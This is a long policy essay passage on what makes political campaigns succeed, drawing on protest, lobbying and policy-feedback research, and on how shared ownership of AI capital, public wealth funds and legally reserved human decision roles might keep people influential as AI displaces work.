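A big protest and a later election victory may both come from the same public anger. In *Do Political Protests Matter*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to separate the effect of protest from the effect of anger. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and federal spending, held rallies in 542 counties on 15 April 2009, and rain kept people at home in some of them. The researchers compared rainy and dry places that had been about equally likely to get rain that day, so the anger should have been similar in both.

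The dry places had bigger rallies, and eighteen months later people there were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly. The average level of strong support was 12%. The movement also had more local organisers and donations there, and its 2010 rallies were about twice as large as they would otherwise have been. Republicans gained roughly one extra vote for every 100 residents in the congressional elections. Sitting members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts.

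If rain affected the vote only by reducing attendance, each extra protester led to 12 or 13 extra Republican votes. Protesters are unlikely to have persuaded that many people at the rallies alone. Madestam and colleagues think people met there, formed local groups and spent the next year and a half recruiting their neighbours.

This estimate assumes that rain affected votes only by making rallies smaller, but a wet rally may also be gloomier and get worse press. Mellon reviewed 289 studies in *Rain, rain, go away* and found 194 possible ways weather could affect political outcomes other than the one a researcher had in mind. And since rain falls on whole regions at once, thousands of counties don't amount to thousands of separate experiments. Madestam and colleagues checked for coincidence by repeating the calculation with rainfall on other dates from 1980 to 2008, and no date produced as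 large an overall effect. The study is therefore good evidence that the rallies mattered, but the figure of 12 or 13 votes is much less reliable.

### When disruption backfires

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied how Black-led protests in the 1960s affected white voters. He compared counties within 100 miles of a protest with similar counties farther away. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby peaceful protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Nearby protests in which participants used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

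Wasow traces the difference to news coverage. When police attacked peaceful marchers, front-page stories presented the marchers as victims of injustice, and the share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by mid-1963. When protesters were violent, newspapers wrote about riots, and by August 1967 about 41% of Americans named crime and disorder as the main problem.

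Wasow also looked at the 137 violent protests that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He estimates that they reduced the Democratic vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 1.8 points, and may have lost the Democrats the presidency. When he used rainfall to predict where the protests happened, the estimate rose to between 5.6 and 7.9 points, but Mellon's objection applies to that estimate too.

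These results may not carry over to other times. The political scientist Ryan Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s riots were far more destructive than recent ones and happened near a peak of racial tension. Enos co-wrote a study that found local voters became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot.

Most disruptive protest today involves blocking roads rather than burning buildings. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff showed people descriptions of protests and found that blocking traffic or damaging property reduced support for the movement, even among sympathetic people. They call this a dilemma because the same tactics attract attention. But disruption can help a movement's more moderate groups. After Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022, people who had heard more about the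 protest became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Their support for climate policy didn't measurably change.

A disruptive group can do its cause some good while making itself unpopular, but only if a moderate group with a clear demand is there to benefit.

### Whose wishes become law?

Winning over the public achieves little if lawmakers ignore public opinion. Martin Gilens collected survey results on 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether each happened within four years. In 2014, he and Benjamin Page used this data to compare the influence of middle-income people, affluent people and organised interest groups. A change had an 18% chance of happening if 20% of affluent people supported it, and a 45% chance if 80% did. The chance was about 30% whether 20% or 80% of middle-income people supported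 the change.

Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, questioned whether the data could show whose preferences shaped policy, since affluent and average Americans mostly wanted the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found only 185 cases where majorities of the two groups disagreed, and the affluent got their way in 53% of them.

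Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found a deeper problem in Gilens's earlier work. To see whom the government listened to, Gilens had looked only at policies on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 points. Enns shows that this can hide the influence of the poor completely. Some invented figures make it easier to see how:

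| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Chance that it becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| The rich | 20% | 30% |
| The rich | 40% | 40% |
| The poor | 60% | 25% |
| The poor | 80% | 35% |

Among the policies the rich prefer, 20 more points of support from the poor raise a policy's chance of passing by 10 points. The same is true among the policies the poor prefer. But a straight line fitted through all four rows is flat, so the poor seem to have no influence. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises because the policies the rich prefer have less support from the poor but pass somewhat more often for some other reason.

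*Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, asks whether that "other reason" isn't just the rich getting their way. Enns replied that the pattern also holds for policies most affluent people opposed. In 1981, for instance, only 24% of them wanted to sell weapons to China. If the sale became more likely because they supported it more than the poor did, most affluent people still weren't getting what they wanted. Enns suspects that organised interests or the very rich pushed for such policies. Gelman could still be right, because Gilens's "affluent" group had family incomes of around $155,000 in 2022 money, and the surveys don't show what billionaires wanted.

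When Enns treated the public as a single group, its opinions predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did. Campaigners therefore have no good reason to think public support is useless. But it isn't enough, since even policy changes that 80% of the public wanted happened only about 43% of the time in Gilens and Page's data.

### Money, lobbyists and elections

Lobbyists often fail too. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for four years and found that 60% of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation in success. The issues were sampled at random from those lobbyists were working on, so the result doesn't come from picking famous defeats. According to UNC Endeavors, the research included more than 300 interviews with lobbyists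 and officials.

Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues explain in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* that money predicted so little partly because rich and poor groups were often on the same side. The rich had also won many of their battles long before. "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it," Baumgartner says in Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*. A review from the Cato Institute adds that money buys a chance to compete, and that the concerns of the poor hardly appear on the agenda. A study of issues lobbyists are already fighting over can't measure the power to keep an issue from coming up.

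The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the findings of Baumgartner and colleagues with those of Gilens and Page, who found that the most powerful interest groups did influence policy. Baumgartner and colleagues compared the resources of opposing sides, while Gilens and Page counted the powerful groups on each side. Both studies used data from before 2010, the year the Supreme Court let companies and unions spend unlimited amounts on election messages.

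The advantage of the status quo comes largely from the number of people who can say no. Suppose a bill has to get past two chambers, a president and the courts, and has a 70% chance at each. Its chance of surviving all four is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%

A campaign therefore has a 24% chance of winning a new law and a 76% chance of stopping one. Baumgartner and colleagues found that when policy did change, it tended to change a lot. This makes sense, since supporters strong enough to overcome every obstacle have little reason to settle for a small change.

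According to Pacific Standard, large reforms are far more often linked to a new president than to donations or lobbyists. That gives campaigns a reason to influence elections, but persuading voters directly is difficult. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that leaflets, calls and doorstep visits had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in a general election. Most voters already supported a party. Persuasion worked better in primaries and in votes on particular policies, where party labels help voters less. Canvassers can also get supporters to vote, which may be enough to win a close race.

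An AI campaign would probably achieve more by getting candidates who might win anyway to adopt its demand, or by putting the demand to voters directly, than by trying to persuade voters to abandon their party.

### Wins that defend themselves

Opponents can repeal a law after a campaign wins it. A law is safer if it creates groups able and willing to defend it, an effect called policy feedback. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell describes how this happened with Social Security, the American state pension. The pension gave older people enough money to retire, time to take part in politics and a benefit to protect. Organisations formed to represent them. Older Americans had once been less politically active than younger adults, but they became the most active age group, and politicians learned not to cut their pensions.

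Feedback is strongest when a reform changes who holds power. American women won the vote at different times in different states, so the economist Grant Miller could compare states before and after the change. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), he found that local spending on public health rose by about a third and child deaths fell by 8% to 15%. The new voters didn't have to win a separate campaign for each clinic, and they could vote against anyone who proposed taking the vote away.

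The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 changed the balance of power between employers and workers. It gave most private-sector workers the right to form unions, made employers bargain with them, and set up a board to enforce these rules. About 1.5 million workers had gone on strike the year before. Scholars disagree about whether the strikes or the Democrats' election gains did more to get the law through Congress, though each probably helped the other. Union membership rose from under 4 million to about 14 million over the next ten years, and unions spent part of their members' dues on electing politicians who supported the law.

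Employers organised too. In 1947, Congress banned several kinds of sympathy action and let states forbid contracts that required workers to pay union dues. The original act is still in force, but only about a tenth of American employees now belong to a union. The act gave workers a way to use their leverage, but it couldn't preserve that leverage when companies moved factories abroad or to states with weak unions.

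Black men in the American South won much more, then lost it. They gained the vote after the Civil War and elected hundreds of officials, but their power depended on federal protection. When that ended, white Southerners used violence, fraud and then new state constitutions to exclude them from politics. Louisiana had more than 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and only 1,342 in 1904. Landowners needed Black labour throughout, but that did not protect their vote. Winning it back took another campaign and a federal law in 1965.

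Some campaign wins change only a rule. Australia began charging large polluters for their carbon emissions in July 2012 and used part of the money to cut income taxes and raise pensions. A new government abolished the charge two years later but kept most of the tax cuts and pension increases, which millions of people would have noticed losing. The benefit of lower emissions was spread across the whole world and several generations, and nobody got a payment for it.

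Like the carbon price, a requirement that a human sign off on AI decisions might not last, since few people would notice if a government quietly dropped it. If staff had a legal right to negotiate over AI, they would have an interest in keeping it. But their power would still depend on somebody enforcing the law after their work was no longer needed.

### Two technologies that campaigns slowed

Opponents of nuclear power won some complete victories. In 1975, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the utility never built it. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but 50.5% of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and it never opened. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, cost about $6 billion and closed in 1989 without selling power commercially. The county government had refused to take part in the evacuation plan that the reactor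 needed.

These campaigns against nuclear power also benefited from rising construction costs, slower growth in electricity demand than expected, and public fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978, but orders had collapsed before the accident. Protesters made the industry's problems worse by adding years of hearings and lawsuits, during which builders kept paying interest.

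French anti-nuclear protesters were just as determined as West German ones but achieved much less. In 1986, Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in four countries and attributed the differences largely to political institutions. West German courts and state governments could delay a project, while France had a centralised government and a state-owned utility that went on to produce most of the country's electricity from nuclear power.

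Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl. Campaigners had succeeded in stopping nuclear power, but they did not control what replaced it. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in 2019 that coal replaced much of the lost electricity after the first closures in 2011, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe moved much faster. American shipments of GM soya arrived in 1996, and by 1999 Britain's main supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. In *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), the sociologist Rachel Schurman attributes this partly to competition between supermarkets. They made nothing extra from GM ingredients, and each could lose customers to a rival that went GM-free first. Campaigners could therefore succeed by putting pressure on supermarkets,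 without having to defeat the biotechnology companies.

European governments approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but the ruling did little to change what European farmers grew. More than half of the EU's members later banned GM cultivation on all or part of their territory, and European farmers still grow only one GM maize, mostly in Spain. Elsewhere, farmers were planting GM crops on about 190 million hectares by 2019. The campaign kept GM crops out of most European fields and off most labels, but they still entered the food chain through imported soya for animal feed.

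This victory also had drawbacks. Golden rice, which scientists modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, spent two decades in development and regulation. The Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, but a court stopped it in 2024 after farmers' and environmental groups sued. Technical problems caused some of the delay, and critics can fairly say that vitamin supplements were available anyway. Large companies can also afford expensive approval procedures more easily than universities or small seed firms can. An expensive AI licence could likewise leave the field to the few companies able to pay for it, which campaigners who want to prevent power concentration should take into account.

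### What carries over to AI

Both campaigns benefited from laws that required permission. A reactor needs a licence and a GM crop needs approval, so opponents could win by getting officials to do nothing. Most uses of AI don't need permission, so campaigners who object to a company putting an AI system in charge of its accounts, for example, have to get a new law passed. If they won a permission requirement for certain uses, such as running benefits or policing, they could block those uses by persuading officials not to grant it.

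AI campaigners need to act quickly, because software spreads in weeks, and once businesses have reorganised around it, keeping it becomes the status quo. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, takes years to build, and protesters can see the site. The campaign against GM food shows that people can act within two or three years, but it had supermarkets to put pressure on. AI campaigners could look for companies that, like the supermarkets, have nervous customers and little to gain from the technology. A newspaper or a private school might qualify, but a bank that saves a lot of money by automating probably wouldn't.

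Campaigns have faced wealthy opponents before, including utilities and seed companies, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that money often fails to win a contested fight. AI companies may have other advantages if governments come to depend on their systems or if the companies use AI to argue their case. They are also likely to have more public support than Monsanto did, because people use their products every day and many like them.

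Gradual disempowerment is hard to campaign against because its harm is spread thinly and governments believe that AI affects their military strength. Campaigners against nuclear weapons testing faced both problems, unlike those who opposed nuclear power stations or GM crops. In the 1950s, tests in the atmosphere scattered small amounts of radioactive material over the whole world, and no family could tell whether it had been harmed. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, collected children's milk teeth and measured the radioactive strontium in them, which gave protesters evidence of exposure to show other parents.

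In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The campaign against testing deserves some of the credit, although the Cuban missile crisis the year before had given the leaders their own reasons to agree. Each side could detect the other's tests above ground, and neither gave up much, because both could keep testing underground. They did so for decades, and their arsenals kept growing.

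AI campaigners could copy the milk teeth survey fairly easily. If hospitals and ministries published how well they coped on days without AI, people could see these institutions becoming more dependent on it before that caused a disaster. The test ban treaty is a less encouraging model. It succeeded because compliance was easy to check and the arms race could continue, whereas a limit on how much governments and armies rely on AI would be hard to check and would restrict the AI race itself.

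## Would shared ownership and income keep people powerful?

If AI takes over most paid work, people will need money from somewhere else. In 2026, American politicians from both main parties and some of the largest AI companies proposed ways to provide it. They mostly discussed how much people should get, but people's power depends at least as much on what they could do if a later government cut the payment. A government that stopped paying a basic income would save money and risk only the voters' reaction, because it wouldn't lose anyone's work the way an employer does when it stops paying wages.

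### Cash or control

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals by how much control each gives people over capital, meaning the machines, software and companies that would earn most of the income. Both work at the research group Epoch AI. Their scale runs from least control to most:

1. **Philanthropy.** The owners of AI choose to give some of their income away.
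2. **Universal basic income.** The government pays everyone cash. Citizens influence companies only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate them.
3. **A public wealth fund.** The state owns shares, so it can also influence companies as a shareholder, and it still gets its dividends if they move abroad.
4. **Universal basic capital.** Each person owns shares, receives the dividends directly and may be able to vote.
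5. **Universal basic capital with kill switches.** Each person owns particular machines and can redirect them, shut them down or even destroy them.

The order isn't strict, since a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than millions of small shareholders acting separately. Trammell and Ho include kill switches mainly to illustrate the principle, and they warn of immense risks to critical infrastructure. But a kill switch does give the same kind of leverage as a strike, because somebody loses output when it is used.

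More control usually means less freedom to spend. Trammell and Ho compare the choice between giving people income and giving them capital to the old argument about whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. People with cash could buy shares or a family farm if they wanted control, or spend the money on something else, such as repairing a roof. They give three reasons why a state might hand out capital anyway. People used to living on wages may save too little, and large investors may get better deals than small ones. Concentrated ownership could also endanger everyone, so one person's shares help to protect other people.

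People might sell shares they ought to keep for that last reason too, since the seller gets the whole price but suffers only a tiny part of the harm from the sale. In 1992, Russia began giving citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs for very little, and a small group of businessmen ended up owning much of Russian industry. A ban on selling would have prevented this, but it would have left poor families with an asset they couldn't sell in an emergency.

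### What could people do if the payments stopped?

| Demand | Who owns the asset | Who can sell it or vote its shares | Who can cancel the benefit | What recipients could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Companies' existing shareholders | Those shareholders | The legislature | Vote, protest, live on savings |
| Taxes on AI profits | Companies' existing shareholders | Those shareholders | The legislature, or companies that move their profits | Vote, protest |
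| Basic services | The state or its contractors | The state or its contractors | The legislature, or managers who let quality slip | Vote, protest; staff could strike if the service still needed them |
| Computing capacity | Usually the data centre's owner | The owner; users might be able to resell their allowance | The legislature or the data centre's operator | Vote, or sue if the law gives them a right to it |
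| Public wealth fund | The state | The fund's managers, under rules the state sets | The legislature, which can spend the income on something else | Vote, or sue if the constitution guarantees a payment |
| Individual shares | Each person | Each person, unless the law restricts it | Companies that stop paying dividends, or a state that confiscates shares | Vote, sue, sell the shares |
| Shares with kill switches | Each person | Each person | Anyone able to disable the switches | Switch the machines off |

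Voting is the main way to defend most shared ownership and income schemes, so they protect people only while elections still decide what the government does. Cash has an advantage over public services because people can save it or give it to a campaign, but services are harder to cut quickly. A government can halve a payment by changing one number in a budget. Closing half the hospitals takes time and angers staff as well as patients, though there would be fewer staff to object if AI ran the hospitals.

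OpenAI wants governments to treat access to AI as something basic, like literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. Its CEO, Sam Altman, suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing power, to use, sell or donate. If companies had to rent that computing power back from citizens, citizens could refuse, much as workers can refuse to work. But someone else would still house the machines, so without legal title and a way to enforce it, a citizen's share would be more like a free subscription than property.

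Individual shares give people more power to resist, but governments have taken private savings before. In late 2010, Hungary's government told people with private pension accounts that they would lose future state pension rights unless they transferred their savings to the state. About 97% did. But the government had to threaten millions of account holders openly, which is harder than leaving a payment out of next year's budget.

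Trammell and Ho think cash payments could succeed, noting that rich countries already support elderly and disabled people. Taxpayers in effect police each other, because each one's taxes help pay for the courts that punish cheats. This arrangement could last indefinitely among people who live off robots, but a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end it.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) expect public ownership to last better than a tax. A president and a narrow majority in Congress can change a tax rate, while selling off public shares would meet more legal and political obstacles. People may also regard dividends as income they have earned. Alaska's record is one test of this theory, since the state has paid residents dividends from a publicly owned fund for more than 40 years.

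### Alaska kept its fund but cut the payments

In 1976, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. The state can invest the fund's principal but can't spend it. A state-owned corporation manages the investments, and individual Alaskans don't own shares in the fund that they could sell or vote.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to almost everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year and intends to stay, including children. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed it, hoped that people who got a cheque would defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it. This deliberate use of policy feedback worked for three decades. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it should use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, 83% said no.

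Then oil prices collapsed. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which fell from an expected $2,050 or so to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017, because the constitution protects the principal but not the dividend. State law still has a formula for the dividend, but the legislature has to approve the payment each year, and the governor can veto it.

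Alaskans also used their votes in 2018, when they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay the full dividend under the formula. The legislature mostly refused. Alaska has no state income or sales tax, so larger dividends meant less money for schools and other services. When Dunleavy cut services in 2019, opponents started a campaign to remove him from office.

The fund now holds over $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but prices have more than tripled since then. Dynan and colleagues are right about the fund, which has survived every fight, but Alaskans went to court and to the polls over the payment and still lost much of it. A campaign that wants a dependable income should try to put both the principal and the payment formula in the constitution. A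 constitutional formula would have forced Alaska to cut services further or bring back an income tax, which is partly why politicians resist it.

### Norway spends its money on services

Norway's parliament set up the country's oil fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The state puts its net income from petroleum into the fund, which a branch of the central bank invests entirely abroad. By 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian.

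Norway's government spends part of the fund on its ordinary budget instead of paying citizens directly, so Trammell and Ho class the arrangement as closer to universal basic services. Under a guideline from 2001, governments should spend about as much each year as they expect the fund to earn after inflation. They first put this at 4% of the fund's value and lowered it to 3% in 2017. The money now covers between a fifth and a quarter of government spending.

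The guideline has no constitutional protection, but it has survived having the Progress Party, which had long campaigned to spend more of the oil money, in government. The party joined the government in 2013, and its leader was finance minister when the limit fell to 3%. The fund's growth made the lower limit easier to adopt, because 3% of a much larger fund still allowed spending to rise. Norway also had a stable democracy before it found oil.

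If a Norwegian government diverted the money, citizens would have no individual claim to sue over. They could vote the government out, and many would have reason to, since nearly everyone uses the services the money funds. Citizens are also protected because the state still needs their work and taxes, but AI could end that need.

Norway's record as a shareholder is less encouraging. The fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, but when it voted against Elon Musk's pay packages at Tesla in 2024 and 2025, other shareholders approved both. In November 2025, parliament suspended the fund's system for excluding companies on ethical grounds, pending a review. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest technology companies. A state that depends on those companies' profits may find it hard to act against them.

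### What did companies and politicians propose?

The most ambitious American proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders in June 2026. He wants AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax, in shares, into a public fund. Broadband Breakfast reports that the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts, and that if a company also does other business, the fund would get a stake only in the AI part. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that an annual payout of 5% of the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

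A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If the commission stayed independent, this would give voters a good deal of influence over AI companies. If a president captured it, he would control half the votes in every large AI company, a dangerous concentration of power.

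Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund and its dividend would shrink. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought the bill was unlikely to become law under Republicans. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) adds that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

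Altman met Sanders and told him 50% was too much. According to Gardels in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Altman has proposed a 2.5% tax, also paid in shares, on companies above a certain size. By July, OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5% stake and hoped other AI companies would do the same. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. Tech Policy Press complains that OpenAI's earlier plan for a public wealth fund relied on "vague mechanisms". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

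Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5% unemployment, it would expand the investment accounts that the government already opens for children, starting with young adults and workers in exposed jobs, and add shares in AI companies to them. It lists basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes on capital gains or AI use only for unemployment above any historical peak, and only as options to study. By then, workers would have lost most of the leverage they need to win these policies. Anthropic would also let people draw on their accounts for retraining or moving house, so someone who lost her job might spend her savings when owning capital was starting to matter.

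Other politicians disagree mainly about who should own the shares. President Trump has discussed voluntary government stakes. Gardels, who has long argued for universal basic capital, reports that Senator Ted Cruz opposes direct government ownership and prefers individual accounts that hold index or mutual funds. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also wants individuals and families to own the shares. Senator Elizabeth Warren would raise taxes on companies and capital gains to pay for health care, education and jobs. Cruz's accounts would spread income more than control, because the firm that runs an index fund usually votes the fund's shares.

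*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that none of the AI companies' plans can work as a social contract, because such contracts come from conflict with people who have the power to demand them. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal amid strikes and pressure from more radical movements. The essay compares the companies' proposals to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun. Its argument fits much of the history of voting rights, but Alaska's dividend is a partial exception. A governor promoted the dividend before most recipients had thought to ask for it, and the recipients defended it afterwards.

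### How big a stake would people need?

Suppose a campaign demands $12,000 a year for every adult in the United States. With about 270 million adults, that would cost $3.24 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's GDP. Dynan and colleagues put the cost of $15,000 for every person, children included, at more than $5 trillion. The public stake needed to fund the payments equals their cost divided by AI profits, which here means all the extra income that AI brings to owners of capital.

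The slow-growth case uses an estimate by Dynan and colleagues that an extra half percentage point of productivity growth a year would make GDP 5% higher after ten years and 16% higher after thirty. It assumes, generously, that owners of capital receive all of the gain. The fast-growth case uses an Anthropic scenario, reported in The State of AI, in which AI raises GDP by 32.4% and capital income by 81.4%, while the labour share falls from 60% to 45.2%. For simplicity, the table applies both to an economy of $32 trillion, about the size of America's today.

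| | Slow growth, after 10 years | Slow growth, after 30 years | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI profits | $1.6 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $10.4 trillion |
| Stake needed to pay each adult $12,000 | More than 100% | 63% | 31% |
| What a 5% stake would pay each adult | About $300 | About $950 | About $1,930 |

With slow growth, no public stake would be large enough after ten years, because all the AI profits together would pay each adult only about $5,900. With fast growth, a 31% stake would be enough if companies paid out everything they earned, but the public would need 62% if they reinvested half. The public would also need that stake in every business that profits from AI, such as banks and hospitals, not just the companies that build it.

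The stakes under discussion would pay much less. The Next Web (2026) valued 5% of OpenAI at about $42.6 billion. A fund that paid out 5% of that each year would give every adult about $8. Sanders's $7 trillion fund would pay about $1,300 per adult, a little over a tenth of the target.

Many fast-growing companies pay no dividends. A fund that owned only their shares would have to sell some each year to make payments, and would lose those shares' votes. If Sanders's fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. A campaign may have to choose between a larger payment now and a say in these companies later.

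Trammell and Ho point out that companies can issue shares without votes, so even a large stake might give people little say. Campaigners who want people to have control would need to ask for voting rights as well as shares.

### Would owning AI companies weaken the will to regulate them?

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to help it grow. A 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who saw the offer as a "political move" to win the administration's favour. The American Action Forum worries that a government shareholder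 would protect established companies from new competitors.

Giving the shares to individuals would reduce the government's conflict of interest but create a similar one among voters. If a third of people's income came from AI profits, policy feedback might lead them to vote against any rule that slowed AI companies down, including rules meant to keep people in charge. Spreading people's shares across the whole economy would weaken this effect, because they would also own the companies that AI firms might harm.

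Dynan and colleagues expect higher taxes on capital to reduce saving, investment and growth. A one-time levy on existing shares would do less damage if investors believed it would not be repeated, but they would have good reason to doubt that.

Companies and their owners could also move abroad. Because capital moves easily between countries, a country that raises taxes alone collects less and loses more growth than one that acts together with others. If the state owns shares in a company, it is entitled to dividends wherever the company goes. But this helps only once the state has the shares, and founders could still start their next company elsewhere. Taxes on consumption are harder to escape because most customers stay where they are. Dynan and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who expect governments to rely more on such taxes as labour's share of income shrinks.

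### People in countries without AI companies

Most of these plans would pay only Americans, although AI companies sell to the whole world and could displace workers anywhere. Anthropic says its framework starts with the United States, and notes that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection. If Congress paid people abroad and later stopped, those people would have no vote in American elections and probably no case in American courts.

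Other governments could tax the AI services that companies sell in their countries, or buy shares in the companies as Norway does, though few have as much money as Norway. In 2026, Britain set up a £500 million fund for AI start-ups, about £7 per person, and many poorer countries couldn't afford even that.

Shares held abroad are also only as safe as the host country allows. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They had a good reason, but the case shows that a government can lose the use of assets it legally owns. A country that relied on income from American AI shares would depend on staying on good terms with the US government.

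## Could rules on AI's role keep people in charge?

A family could live comfortably on dividends from AI companies while software set its taxes, judged its lawsuits and decided whether its son got bail. To keep any influence over such decisions, people would need both an income and rules about what AI may do.

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible responses to gradual disempowerment into four kinds:

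1. **Measuring** how much influence people have lost, so that they notice in time.
2. **Limiting AI's influence**, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, keeping AI systems out of some fields or restricting what they may own.
3. **Strengthening human influence**, through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests.
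4. **Making whole systems serve people.** This is still a research question. Nobody has a convincing picture of an economy or state that uses very capable AI throughout and keeps people influential.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. A limit gives up some of the value AI could create, and the more it gives up, the harder companies will try to get round it. A hospital will put up with a rule that costs it one salary, but a bank that loses a tenth of its profit to a rule will hire lawyers to find a loophole, or move the work abroad. If only some countries adopt the limits, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Still, if people's leverage is going to shrink, a stopgap that holds for ten years would be worth having, because people could use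 those years to win something more durable.

### When a human decision becomes a rubber stamp

The simplest limit is a reserved role, a decision that by law a person must make. The idea has support from actors' and teachers' unions, Christian groups and AI safety organisations, which all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that people must never delegate certain decisions, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He wants "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" wherever life, freedom or the use of force is at stake.

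Existing rules mostly require less. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right not to face decisions that seriously affect them and are based "solely" on automated processing. There are exceptions for some contracts, for consent and for decisions that other laws authorise. An employer might try to satisfy the law by having somebody click "approve". The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

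A heavy workload can turn even a diligent official into a rubber stamp. An official who decides 12 benefit claims in an eight-hour day has 40 minutes for each. If software prepares 240 claims a day and she has to sign them all, she has two minutes. She sees the software's summary instead of the file, and if she wrongly overrules it, she alone is blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls. A badly designed role reserved for people can therefore be worse than none, since it shields those who bought the software from blame.

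Giving every claim 40 minutes again would take 20 officials and eliminate the saving. A cheaper rule would require three officials instead of one. The second official would decide 12 randomly chosen claims a day without seeing what the software recommends. She would stay able to do the job, and auditors could use her disagreements with the software to decide where to look. Over 250 working days she would decide 3,000 claims, so if the software got 2% wrong, her sample would include about 60 of its mistakes. The third official could hear appeals for 40 minutes each, as long as no more than one claimant in 20 appealed.

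The law also has to cover decisions that a person signs but software effectively makes. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA said that the bank had made the decision, but the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under that test, software's recommendation still counts as an automated decision if an official nearly always follows it.

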